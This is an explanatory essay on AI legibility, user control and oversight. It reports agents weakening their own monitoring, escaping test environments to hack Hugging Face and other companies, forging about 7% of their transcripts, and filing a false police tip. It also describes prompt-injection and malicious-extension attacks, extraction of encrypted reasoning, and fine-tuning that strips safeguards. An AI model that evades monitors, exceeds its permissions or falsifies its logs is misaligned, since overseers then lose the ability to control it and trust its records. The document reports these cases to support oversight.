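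A program that is uncertain about part of a job can still do the rest. If LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the user to choose. An agent that can't determine which files are duplicates could list the candidates instead of deleting them. LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it let users set the thresholds. Microsoft's Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered help in Office, became the standard example of the opposite approach, and *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) cites it as a warning about overzealous agents.

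The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. LookOut made one kind of decision, and Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 emails. A general agent has to judge actions that nobody has labelled in advance. If it wrongly concludes that its instructions cover an action, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they weakened their own monitoring, its estimate of p will be close to 1 and it will go ahead.

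### Seeing inside and making changes

"Openness" can mean two things in computing. A system is open to inspection if people can see its workings, and open to change if users or third parties can alter or extend it. Microsoft Windows has long been open to change but not to inspection, because anyone can write programs for it but Microsoft keeps most of the source code secret. TiVo did the reverse with its video recorders, publishing the source code of the Linux software inside them but preventing the machines from running modified versions.

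Letting people see more of how a system works doesn't always give them more control. In the debate, Shneiderman used the example of saving a document. The computer may compress the file, scatter the pieces across the disk and move them later, but the user sees only a file that stays where they put it. Someone who had to choose the disk blocks by hand would know more about the machine but have less control over it, since one slip could overwrite part of another document. A car's ignition also hides computation. The driver turns the key and the engine starts, while the software adjusts for the temperature.

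An interface can hide activity without taking control away from users as long as that activity doesn't change anything they care about. File-syncing software, for example, takes control away when it moves a document to a remote server but leaves its icon in the folder, because the owner may not find out until they try to open it without an internet connection. Menus that rearrange themselves to suit the user cause a milder version of the problem, because people have to stop and work out what has changed. People also lose control when options are unadvertised, as with some of ChatGPT's styles, because they can't choose an option they don't know about.

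When an agent tidies a folder, the user needs the names of the files it deleted and a way to restore them. A log of every system call would make that information hard to find, and the message "folder tidied" would omit it. Someone investigating why the agent deleted a contract also needs the log, so a designer should keep it available even if most people never open it. Companies sometimes hide information for reasons unrelated to helping users, such as keeping a model's reasoning from competitors.

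### Computers that run anyone's program

The personal computer was unusually open to change, and Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, credits much of its success to this openness. He uses "generativity" to mean the capacity of unconnected and unaccredited people to build and spread software. He cites an estimate of 18 million amateur programmers worldwide, about three times the number of professionals. In *Law and Technology* (2009), he calls the era of freely programmable computers an anomaly. Established companies had bet on closed networks such as CompuServe and AOL, but inventions from obscure places beat them.

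The same freedom let in malware, because a computer that lets its owner run any program also lets its owner run a harmful one. Fixing every bug in the operating system wouldn't have prevented this, but the system's design made it much worse. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) explains that programs on Windows and Unix ran with the user's full authority. A card game only needs to draw cards and save a score, but it could also read the owner's tax returns and email them to a stranger.

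Email worms such as MyDoom and Sobig relied on the fact that a double-click could either open a document or launch a program with complete access to the user's account. People who only meant to read an attachment gave the worm control of their computers, and the interface never let them choose between reading a file and running it.

Zittrain feared that consumers would get tired of malware and switch to locked devices, which would be safer and easier to use but closed to amateurs. He argued that many of the internet's central uses would never have developed if it had become closed by 1994. As a compromise, he suggested giving computers a safe mode for everyday work and an experimental mode for unfamiliar programs. He also wanted tools that would warn people about new software based on the experience of others who had already run it.

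### What phones changed

Apple released the iPhone a year after Zittrain's article, and phones soon combined three protections that most personal computers had lacked. The operating system isolates each app from other apps' data. A store can review apps before people install them. Apps need permission to use sensitive things such as the camera or the contact list.

Android at first relied mainly on permissions to protect users, since Google did not review apps in advance. After a user pressed "Download", a final page listed every permission the app requested, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether this protected users. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory as they installed apps.

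| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Paid attention to permissions during an installation (both groups) | 17% |
| Did not know that permissions existed (laboratory) | 42% |
| Answered all three comprehension questions correctly (survey) | 3% |
| Showed competent but imperfect understanding (laboratory) | 24% |
| Could describe a time when permissions made them cancel (laboratory) | 20% |

The 3% comes from a strict test that required people to pick every correct option and no wrong ones. Even the researchers had the wrong answer to the camera question until they discovered that any app could see a user's photo library without asking for permission. If specialists in phone security could miss that, an ordinary user had little chance of giving informed consent.

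Felt and colleagues judged Android's permission system neither a total success nor a complete failure. They thought the attentive fifth of users might protect the rest by complaining in reviews about apps that requested too many permissions, much as Zittrain had hoped. In 2015, Android began asking for the most sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, and letting people refuse one without giving up the app. A request for the microphone makes more sense to someone who has just pressed "Record". But it still interrupts a task, and people can still dismiss it without reading it.

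### Who controls a closed device?

App store review protects people who never read warnings. But it also lets the company that runs the store decide which apps can compete with its own and what fees their developers pay.

Apple has long argued that a single reviewed store keeps malware and scams off iPhones, and that customers who want this protection should be able to buy it. Critics reply that the store also protects Apple's commission, and that phone owners should be able to install what they like. The European Union largely took the critics' side in its Digital Markets Act, whose obligations have applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. The Act requires Apple to let EU users install apps from other sources, but allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple now permits other app stores in the EU, but it still checks every app for basic safety and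 charges developers fees.

In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple appealed, and that September it called for the repeal of the law, which it said exposed users to new risks and had delayed features in Europe. Outsiders cannot easily test either side's claims about safety, because Apple designs both the restrictions and the alternatives to them.

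Google has moved in the other direction. In August 2025 it announced that Android phones would begin to block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. After protests, it promised a separate route for experienced users who accept the risk of installing these apps. This route resembles Zittrain's experimental mode and has the same weakness, because a scammer can talk a victim through the extra steps over the phone.

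Zittrain also warned that governments could use any controls that companies built to block bad software. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after a request from the Justice Department. Apple cited a risk to the officers' safety. American iPhone users had no other app store to get the app from, while on personal computers the government would have had to persuade each owner not to use it.

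### Choosing an object as permission to use it

People work around security that gets in their way. Norman (2010), in *When security gets in the way*, recalls a conference on usable security at Google where the toilets were inside a restricted area, so the experts attending propped the locked door open with a brick.

Yee's answer is to get permission from something the user was going to do anyway. He calls the usual method security by admonition, in which a program tries to do something and the computer warns the user or asks for confirmation. The alternative is security by designation. A file picker shows how it works:

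1. A word processor starts with access to its own files and nothing else.
2. The user chooses "Open", and the operating system, rather than the word processor, displays the list of files.
3. The user picks a letter.
4. The operating system gives the word processor access to that letter.

The user does what they would have done without any security, and never sees a warning. They also know why they are granting access, because they started the process. When the program starts the process and a warning appears, the user has to guess the reason. Yee proposed the same approach for email, so that picking a name from the address book would let a program write only to that person. A worm couldn't then send itself to everyone the victim knew.

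Phones have since adopted this design for pictures. When someone adds a photo to a message, the iPhone or Android can display a photo picker itself and give the app only the photos the person selects. An app that uses the picker doesn't need permission to see the whole library, so the misunderstanding in Felt and colleagues' camera question can't do much harm.

Designation doesn't suit every program. A search tool has to read the whole disk, and nobody would select every file by hand, so Yee suggested that users grant such access once by installing the tool in a special folder. A program can also misuse a file the user chose. Warnings are still necessary when the computer can't distinguish a harmful action from a useful one, but Yee wanted designers to inform people without interrupting them where possible.

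### Agents and third-party extensions

Many AI agents run with their user's full authority, as older personal computer software did. Users then add extensions from strangers, often connecting them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let developers link any compatible agent to email, databases and other services.

Openness to change is attractive in AI systems for the same reasons it was on personal computers. An AI company can't anticipate every tool that a dentist's office or a physics laboratory will want, and if it approved each extension itself, it could exclude its competitors' tools. Openness also brings the same dangers, and prompt injection adds another, because an attacker can redirect an agent that already has access to the machine without having to install a harmful program.

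Three cases show different weaknesses:

- In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a public discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent whose user had asked it to look through the discussions on that public project could then copy information from the user's private projects into public view.
- In September 2025, another security company, Koi, reported on postmark-mcp, an extension that let agents send email. Fifteen versions had worked properly. The next one added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address.
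- In February 2026, Koi examined 2,857 extensions in the public collection for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and identified 341 as malicious. Most told people to install a supposed prerequisite, which was really software for stealing passwords.

Store review would probably have caught many of the malicious OpenClaw extensions, and the project soon began scanning submissions for malware. Review is less useful against an extension that is harmless for fifteen versions, unless someone checks every update. It also would not have helped on GitHub, because the extension was legitimate and the attack came through text the agent read.

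Yee's method would have limited the damage in the first two cases. If choosing a public project had given the agent access to that project alone, the agent would have had no private information to leak. If the email extension could have written only to recipients the user had picked, it could not have sent the hidden copy. In both cases, the user had already made the relevant choice, but the software gave the agent or extension far more authority than that choice implied.

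People use agents partly to avoid choosing things themselves. Someone who asks an agent to find the contract with a certain clause can't select the file in advance, because they don't know which one it is. A designer can still let the user choose something larger, such as one folder for one afternoon, and can separate permission to read from permission to send. An agent that can search every contract but has no way to contact the outside world can't leak them. Selecting a folder is also a practical way for users to set the limits that automatic permission checkers lacked in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because it doesn't require writing a policy.

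### Models that anyone can download

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can change the model by training it further. Researchers can also study its activations and read its full written reasoning, but they can inspect the model only in part, because the weights are billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

That partial access has helped research on legibility. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, and within about a year outside researchers had measured how useful its reasoning was to weaker models and trained it to reason more informatively. They couldn't have retrained a model they could only reach through a company's website.

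Open weights can also give users control over what they depend on. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese government censorship. Users of closed models have no such option, and they can't keep a copy of a model that the company withdraws. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it for paying customers after complaints, and retired it from the service in February 2026.

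Opponents of releasing the most capable models point out that the same freedom lets people remove safeguards. A user can retrain a model to comply with dangerous requests it previously refused, and the developer cannot see this happening or recall the weights. To assess this risk before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the resulting model was less capable than o3, one of the company's closed models, and added little to what other open models could already do. This is reasonable evidence about the risk at the time of release, but weaker evidence about later years, when attackers will have better methods for modifying the same weights.

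Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before pretraining. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method offers less protection when a model can search for that information.

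The lessons from phones and personal computers apply only partly to this dispute. Isolation and file pickers protect users from software that does more than they want, but they don't help when someone retrains a model to assist with an attack, because the model is doing what its user wants and the people it endangers never get a permission request.

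## What does legibility cost, and who pays for it?

Making an AI system legible takes developers and users money and time, and sometimes reduces its performance, while much of the benefit can go to outsiders who never chose the system. A firm may therefore turn down a legible system even when its total benefit outweighs these drawbacks. Developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, partly because competitors can train on it. Legibility pays for itself in some markets, and the law can require it in others. However, the European Union has postponed its main rules on the subject until December 2027 at the earliest.

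### The costs

The examples below come from very different systems and tasks, so adding them together would be meaningless.

| Cost | Example | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower performance | OpenAI's prover-verifier game reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for correctness-only training | Users, who get more wrong answers |
| Longer reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 881 tokens on graduate science questions, compared with 261 after compression | Customers who pay by the token |
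| Extra training | Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense ones | The developer |
| Human review | Judges spent about nine minutes on each program in Wen and colleagues' experiment | The user or the user's employer |
| Slower work | Anthropic says business customers complete about 25% more code submissions when a classifier replaces most approval requests | The user or the user's employer |
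| Loss of trade secrets | Rivals can train their own models on visible reasoning | The developer |

Whoever pays first may pass the cost on. For example, a developer can recover the cost of training through higher prices if its competitors face the same cost.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the small loss of capability from using a smaller, easier-to-monitor model in place of a larger one. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then had each one reason for different lengths of time. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But OpenAI found that the larger model would do slightly better if it used the same amount of compute to reason for longer. OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would have to wait.

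*CoT Monitoring* uses the same term differently, for the improvement a developer gives up by not training hard against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A developer could incur both taxes at once.

More capable models aren't always less monitorable, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that capability and monitorability were weakly related, and that the relationship varied by task. As the small model Qwen3-4B became more capable, its reasoning tended to become less monitorable in mathematics but more monitorable in coding. But when the researchers trained another small model to follow instructions, its reasoning became highly monitorable and its performance fell substantially.

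Developers can also save computation by inspecting only some answers closely. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and letting a monitor read the new reasoning. This made the models easier to monitor, and developers need to do it only when an answer needs a closer look. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, not the reasoning behind it.

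### Why a firm might refuse a worthwhile system

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 5% of tasks, and each error that nobody catches costs $1,000. People currently catch half of the errors, and a more legible system would let them catch 70%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

benefit of legibility = 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.50) × $1,000 = $10 per task

If legibility costs $7 per task, the overall gain is $3. The $7 might pay for seven minutes of review by someone who earns $60 an hour.

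Now suppose half the harm falls on outsiders, such as people whose loan applications the system wrongly rejects. The firm would gain only $5 per task by paying $7, a loss of $2, so it declines, even though the firm and the outsiders together would have been better off if it had paid.

Several changes could alter the decision:

| Situation | Benefit to the firm | Cost to the firm | Does the firm adopt it? | Overall gain from adoption |
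|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5.00 | $7.00 | No | $3.00 |
| Outsiders recover half their losses from the firm | $7.50 | $7.00 | Yes | $3.00 |
| The firm applies it only to the riskiest half of tasks, which contain 80% of the errors | $4.00 | $3.50 | Yes | $4.50 |
| The error rate falls to 1% | $1.00 | $7.00 | No | −$5.00 |

Liability can change the firm's decision even if outsiders recover only part of their losses. Making legibility cheaper and better targeted also works, and it produces the largest overall gain in this example. But when errors are rare and cost only $1,000 each, the firm is right to refuse to pay for legibility.

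Rare disasters make the calculation much harder. If one task in ten million causes a loss of $1 billion, catching an extra 20% of such cases is worth $20 per task. If the true rate is one in a hundred million, it is worth $2. A firm deciding whether to spend $7 per task needs to know which rate is right, and it can't learn this from ordinary experience with the system.

Competition also discourages firms from paying for legibility unless their customers value it. A firm that pays for it has to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower profit. This is an argument for rules that apply to every firm.

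### Why developers show summaries

In 2024, OpenAI decided to hide the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users. It wanted monitors to be able to see what the model was considering, so it did not want to train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. But untrained reasoning may contain things that a company would not want to publish, so users got a summary. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the raw reasoning.

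The need to monitor models is a serious reason to hide their raw reasoning from the public. If users could read it, their complaints would give a developer a reason to train the reasoning to look better, and such training can teach a model to hide things. But this is not a reason to hide the reasoning from auditors.

Anthropic now emphasises copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

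- DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000 exchanges, which targeted reasoning among other things. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.
- Moonshot held over 3.4 million, mainly about coding, tool use and computer use. It later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- MiniMax held over 13 million, which targeted coding and tool use.

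Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it made the attributions itself, using network addresses, account data and information from other firms. It also argues that copying is dangerous, because a distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

If Anthropic's account is right, hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. About four fifths of the exchanges came from a campaign aimed at coding and tool use, where a competitor can learn a lot from the answers and actions alone. DeepSeek's prompts also got Claude to write step-by-step reasoning without access to its real chain of thought. Copying the real reasoning would still be easier if it were visible.

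Developers now protect their models' reasoning in several ways. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its consoles, but its API (the interface that other software uses to access a model) returns only a signed code that people can't read. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that for the recent model Claude Mythos Preview, the API leaves out the reasoning by default and supplies a summary on request.

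Claude's API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted blocks, which a customer's software sends back with each new message so that Claude can continue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user can get around the encryption by editing the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API therefore returns an error if anything before an encrypted block has changed, unless the customer agrees to have the block removed. On several other recent models, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

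Some of the cost falls on customers who aren't copying anything. Software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or changes an agent's tools halfway through a job may need rewriting. Removing the blocks instead can significantly increase the number of tokens customers pay for. They get some privacy in return, because someone with a leaked transcript can't read the reasoning in it.

### What users and researchers object to

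In 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its workspace for developers. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers had used the reasoning to find where the model went wrong. One said that without the reasoning, they had to guess why the model had failed and kept repeating fixes that didn't work. In *Massive Regression*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, another user wanted to see the model reading and following custom instructions in every response.

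In its reply in *Massive Regression*, Google largely accepted the complaint. It promised better summaries and said that raw reasoning could become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more during their reasoning.

Raw reasoning can help a developer find a fault even though it may be unfaithful. If the reasoning shows that the model misread a date, the developer can correct the prompt and see whether the answer improves.

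Customers also pay for text they can't read. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude 4 customers pay for every token of the original reasoning but receive only a summary. If Claude reasons for 5,000 tokens and the summary contains 400, the customer pays for all 5,000 and can't check whether the other 4,600 were useful.

Some users don't realise that they are seeing a summary of the model's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs saved by Claude Code and finding a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning. According to McCanna, customers can get the full text only through an enterprise agreement. The people who can read the reasoning are therefore those with bargaining power, who may not be the ones with the most at stake.

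*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), by an author at the Social Science Research Council, argues that hiding a model's reasoning is more than a technical choice because it determines whether users and outside auditors can interpret the system. AI developers could address much of the auditors' objection by sharing raw reasoning confidentially, as several have done with METR. This would limit copying, but it wouldn't help the programmer who has to guess why a program failed.

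### When legibility pays for itself

The simplest way for legibility to pay for itself is by making debugging faster. In the worked example, legibility cost $7 per task. If developers earn $60 an hour, saving seven minutes of debugging per task would cover that cost, even without counting the errors that legibility prevented.

Some evidence for this comes from outside the companies that sell AI. For example, Rudin's simple model of manhole fires helped power engineers correct their data with no loss of accuracy. The complaints about Gemini also suggest that developers value visible reasoning, although we can't tell from them how much anyone would pay for it.

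Early detection of a serious incident could be worth far more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was assessing its own monitor after the event, so this is weaker evidence than a real detection.

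Readable reasoning was useful afterwards. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and Henry notes that they reported no analysis of the model's internals. The transcripts were not entirely reliable. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that had gone undetected.

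Hugging Face would have received much of the benefit of an earlier warning, while OpenAI would have paid for the monitoring. This is the same division as in the worked example, although OpenAI's reputation also suffered.

Trust is a less dependable source of income, because users in Naveed and Fain's experiment trusted the accurate assistant less than the ordinary one. A company can also win trust with explanations that sound good but don't help people catch errors.

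Liability can reward either legibility or opacity. Suppose an agent damages a customer's records. Its readable reasoning might prove that the developer couldn't have foreseen the problem, or it might show that the agent had discussed the danger and nobody had read the warning. A developer without a record of that reasoning could argue that the failure was too complex to foresee. If courts accept that argument, opacity reduces what the developer has to pay. If they treat opacity as the developer's choice and count the missing record against the developer, developers have a reason to keep such records.

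In regulated industries, a company may have to make its AI system legible in order to sell it. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, so even an accurate model is of limited use for that decision if the lender can't get those reasons from it. This requirement doesn't necessarily create demand for legible language models, since a bank can make the decision with a readable scorecard and use an opaque model to draft the letter.

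Some companies sell interpretability as a feature. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* describes Ember, a tool that finds visual concepts inside an image-generating model and lets users paint with them. Anthropic has invested in the company that makes it. Customers are paying for a useful new way to control images, so their spending doesn't show what anyone would pay for safety.

### What European law will require

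Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act can require companies to make high-risk AI systems legible even when they wouldn't profit from it. These systems include ones that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Their mistakes often harm people who neither developed nor bought the system.

Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, among other things. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override or stop the system and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

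The Act requires providers to build in the means of oversight, and the organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Both articles were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. These are the new dates, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*:

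- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products

Danish Standards explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could put the legal requirements into practice. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* notes that the amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach. The delay saves companies money and gives them time to prepare, but job applicants and others the Act was supposed to protect have to wait at least another 16 months.

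Even then, Articles 13 and 14 won't cover many of the systems that come up in debates about written reasoning. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so a general coding agent doesn't qualify just by being powerful. The articles also don't require anyone to publish a raw chain of thought. A loan-scoring system could comply if it gave bank staff clear reasons, explained its limitations and let them reverse its decisions.

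### Should the law protect scrutability?

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that gains in capability must not make systems harder to scrutinize. The paper begins with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

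Accountability often depends on knowing why something happened. Without a record of what OpenAI's agents considered before they weakened their own monitoring in October, it would be harder to tell a misunderstanding from deliberate evasion, or to decide whether the developer should have seen the problem coming. But the Hugging Face case shows that readable reasoning can't help prevent an incident unless someone reads it in time. A duty to keep models understandable would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor them.

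One objection to such duties, raised in Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI*, is that people manage to work together without being able to inspect one another's brains. This is a good reason not to demand a complete account of a model's internals. But society has other ways of holding people to account, such as questioning witnesses and punishing offenders, and it is unclear how well these would work on AI agents. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model, so one hidden fault may appear in many places at once.

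Another objection is that companies may comply by producing explanations that don't help anybody. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* reports that organisations usually put engineering priorities first and that explainability has largely failed users and affected communities. The experiments on explanations and human review also support this objection. But Brookings responds to this evidence by recommending that organisations and standards bodies state which goals their explanations should serve, so that the public can hold developers to them. A regulator could go further and test whether overseers catch planted errors, instead of checking only that an explanation exists.

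The cost of complying is also a reason for caution. In a published proposal, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Winter is director, notes that regulating too early could stifle useful innovation and that AI will probably make compliance much cheaper. Legislators could therefore pass a law now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. In LawAI's example, a rule on exporting risky models would take effect when an automated system could identify the models the rule covers with error rates of no more than 1%, for at most $10,000 per model.

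Using AI for compliance work would make some legal duties more affordable, especially for small companies. An AI system can compile documents and run tests cheaply, but it can't remove the performance loss from a more legible design or the delay while a person reviews a decision. Waiting for AI to check AI is also circular, because a regulator would have to trust the automated checker.

Other proposals are mainly about reporting. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, and design their systems to preserve those properties. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report the opaque serial depth of their models, which is roughly how many steps a model can compute in sequence without writing anything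 a person could read. Outside experts would verify the figures, run their own tests and publish the results. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers unreleased models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This matters because a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily before it has built products around it. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest in seeing how they make the trade-off justifies this. Reporting a model's serial depth would reveal much less to competitors than publishing its reasoning.
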